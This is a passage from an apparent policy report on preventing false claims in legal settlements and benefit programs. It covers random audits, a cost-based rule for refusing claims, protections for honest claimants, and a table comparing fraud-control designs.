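Random audits can work well against bulk filers. Suppose administrators investigate 2% of all claims, always recognise a false one, and then stop all payments to its account. An honest person with one claim has a 2% chance of an audit. An account that receives payments for 56 false claims has a 68% chance of at least one audit, or 94% if administrators investigate 5% of claims. Administrators would have to share results, because a single settlement might send only two payments to the account, and the chance of an audit at the 2% rate would then be about 4%.

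Audits also show how many false claims get through. People who miss the auditor's letter may lose their money, so the payer should follow up before treating silence as fraud. None of the settlements described earlier appears to have used random audits.

### Settlement terms

Jones Day, a law firm that defends companies, advises defendants to cap the fund, choose an administrator whose fraud controls they can verify, shift some of the risk to the administrator by contract, and reserve the right to reject claims with significant signs of fraud.

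A cap doesn't stop false claims and only shifts their cost to honest claimants, as in the Evenflo settlement. Shifting risk to the administrator can also harm honest claimants, because an administrator that pays for each false claim it accepts, but nothing for each honest one it refuses, will tend to refuse too many.

The parties could correct this by requiring the administrator to investigate a random sample of refused claims and to pay for its mistakes, whether it refused a valid claim or accepted a fraudulent one. They could also write the signs of fraud and the claimant's right to respond into the agreement, so that the judge could review both before approving it.

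### When to refuse a claim

These designs usually leave the payer with a suspicion, and it still has to decide whether to pay. A simple rule compares the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let *P* be the chance that a claim is false, *L* the loss from paying a false claim, and *H* the harm from refusing an honest person. The payer should refuse the claim when

*P·L* > (1 − *P*)·*H*, or equivalently, when *P* > *H*/(*L* + *H*).

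The table applies this to a $48 settlement payment and to four weeks of unemployment benefit at an assumed $300 a week. Each dollar of lost benefit counts as four dollars of harm, as in the earlier comparison of honest and false claimants.

| Claim | *L* | *H* | Refuse if the chance of fraud is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 settlement payment | $48 | $48 | 50% |
| Month's benefit | $1,200 | $4,800 | 80% |
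| Month's benefit, if a false claim also does $2,000 of harm to an identity theft victim | $3,200 | $4,800 | 60% |
| Month's benefit, if refusal also leads to $5,000 of costs such as eviction | $1,200 | $9,800 | 89% |

Administrators have an old rule that it is better to pay ten bad actors than refuse one honest person. Under that rule, the harm of refusing an honest claimant (*H*) is ten times the loss from paying a fraudulent one (*L*), so the payer would refuse a claim only if the probability of fraud were above 91%. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* doesn't use this formula, but it weighs risks to users alongside risks to the organisation.

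At the 80% threshold, only a match with a dead person's number would have justified refusing a month's benefit outright. The other three signals would have justified a closer look. A match across states, at 25%, would not have met even the 50% threshold for refusal.

Checking more closely is a third option, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the claim. Suppose a claim has a 57% chance of being false, the average for the four samples, and a clerk can find out for $50. For the month's benefit, the expected cost is $684 if the agency pays and $2,064 if it refuses, both far more than the cost of the check. For the $48 settlement payment, the expected costs are about $27 and $21, so the check costs more than either. This is why settlements rely on automated refusals, and why such refusals are hard to defend for benefits.

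AI changes the rule mainly through *P*. Suppose half of all claims are false, and 90% of honest claimants but only 5% of false ones send a convincing receipt. A claim with a receipt then has about a 5% chance of being false. If easier forgery lets 80% of false claimants send one, the chance rises to 47%, and a genuine receipt does little to show that a claimant is honest.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of *P*, and the payer can treat a fraud score as a probability only after auditing a sample of claims at each score.

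### What protects honest claimants

Some honest people will fail the checks, however they are designed. NIST's *Change Log* lists a new subsection in the 2025 guidelines on redress, meaning how people can complain and have mistakes corrected. ATARC's *Implementation Guide* (2026), written by a working group on identity management, lists redress among the key operational requirements for agencies adopting the guidelines. Four protections seem most important.

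Telling claimants why a check failed helps them correct errors. Michigan claimants said the agency had not told them about wage errors, which, if true, would have made those errors hard to correct. But a detailed reason can also show a thief which stolen detail to fix. Temoshok and colleagues require providers to stop unsuccessful applicants from working out which of their details match official records. A payer could tell everyone what kind of problem it found and what evidence would resolve it, but give the exact mismatch only after the person has proved who they are.

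For benefits, deciding appeals within one payment cycle would prevent much of the harm from wrongful rejections. For settlements, appeals should come before the administrator divides the fund. AI agents can write appeals as easily as claims, so a payer that reads every letter could be overwhelmed. Requiring something that is hard to obtain in bulk, such as a code sent by post, would limit this. The person who reviews an appeal should be able to overrule the software.

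People should be able to file and appeal by post, by phone or in person. Evenflo's administrator accepted every paper claim, which suggests that bulk filers did not bother with paper. They might start using it if it became the easiest way to file, so offline claims need their own checks. Offline services also need enough staff, because a phone line as overloaded as the IRS's helps few people.

**Published error rates.** The guidelines require identity providers to publish test results for face matching and document scanning. Providers must also monitor their other fraud checks but don't have to publish the results. Payers should report how many false claims get through, how many honest people each check stops, how long those people wait and how many never finish. Settlement administrators could use known buyers' claims to estimate how many honest people each check stops, as Epiq could for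 Evenflo.

### The designs compared

| Design | False claims it stops | Effect of AI agents | Honest people it shuts out | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment without a form | Nearly all, since nobody can file | Almost none | People missing from the records or with old addresses | 55% of cheques cashed, in older settlements |
| Unique notice codes | Claims by anyone without a notice | Little, unless someone steals the codes | Unknown buyers and people who ignore the notice | Good in the Evenflo case, where known buyers made up 46% of accepted claims |
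| Claimant's documents | Claims worth less than a forgery | Severe, unless the issuer can confirm the document | People who kept no records | Weak: three or so forms in one study |
| Identity proofing | Invented people and many stolen identities | Growing, through forged images and video | People without ID, a suitable phone or a findable record | Federal limits on errors, but few counts of honest people who fail |
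| Personhood credentials | Many claims by one person in one settlement | Little by design, but people could rent out credentials | People without the documents an issuer requires | A proposal, with no results from a payer |
| Limits on payout destinations | Many claims paid to one account | Little, unless accounts become easier to open | People who share an account or address | Fewer shared destinations in 2024, after better screening |
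| Data matching | Claims that contradict a record or reuse details | Little, except for single claims with real details | People with wrong or out-of-date records | 25% to 85% of sampled flagged claimants confirmed as fraudulent |
| Staged payment and random audits | Claims that fail a later check, and bulk claims to one account | Moderate, if later stages only need another form | People who can't wait or who miss the auditor's letter | Mostly calculation |
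| Capped funds and other terms | None directly | None | Honest claimants lose part of their payment | Clear in fixed-fund cases such as Evenflo |
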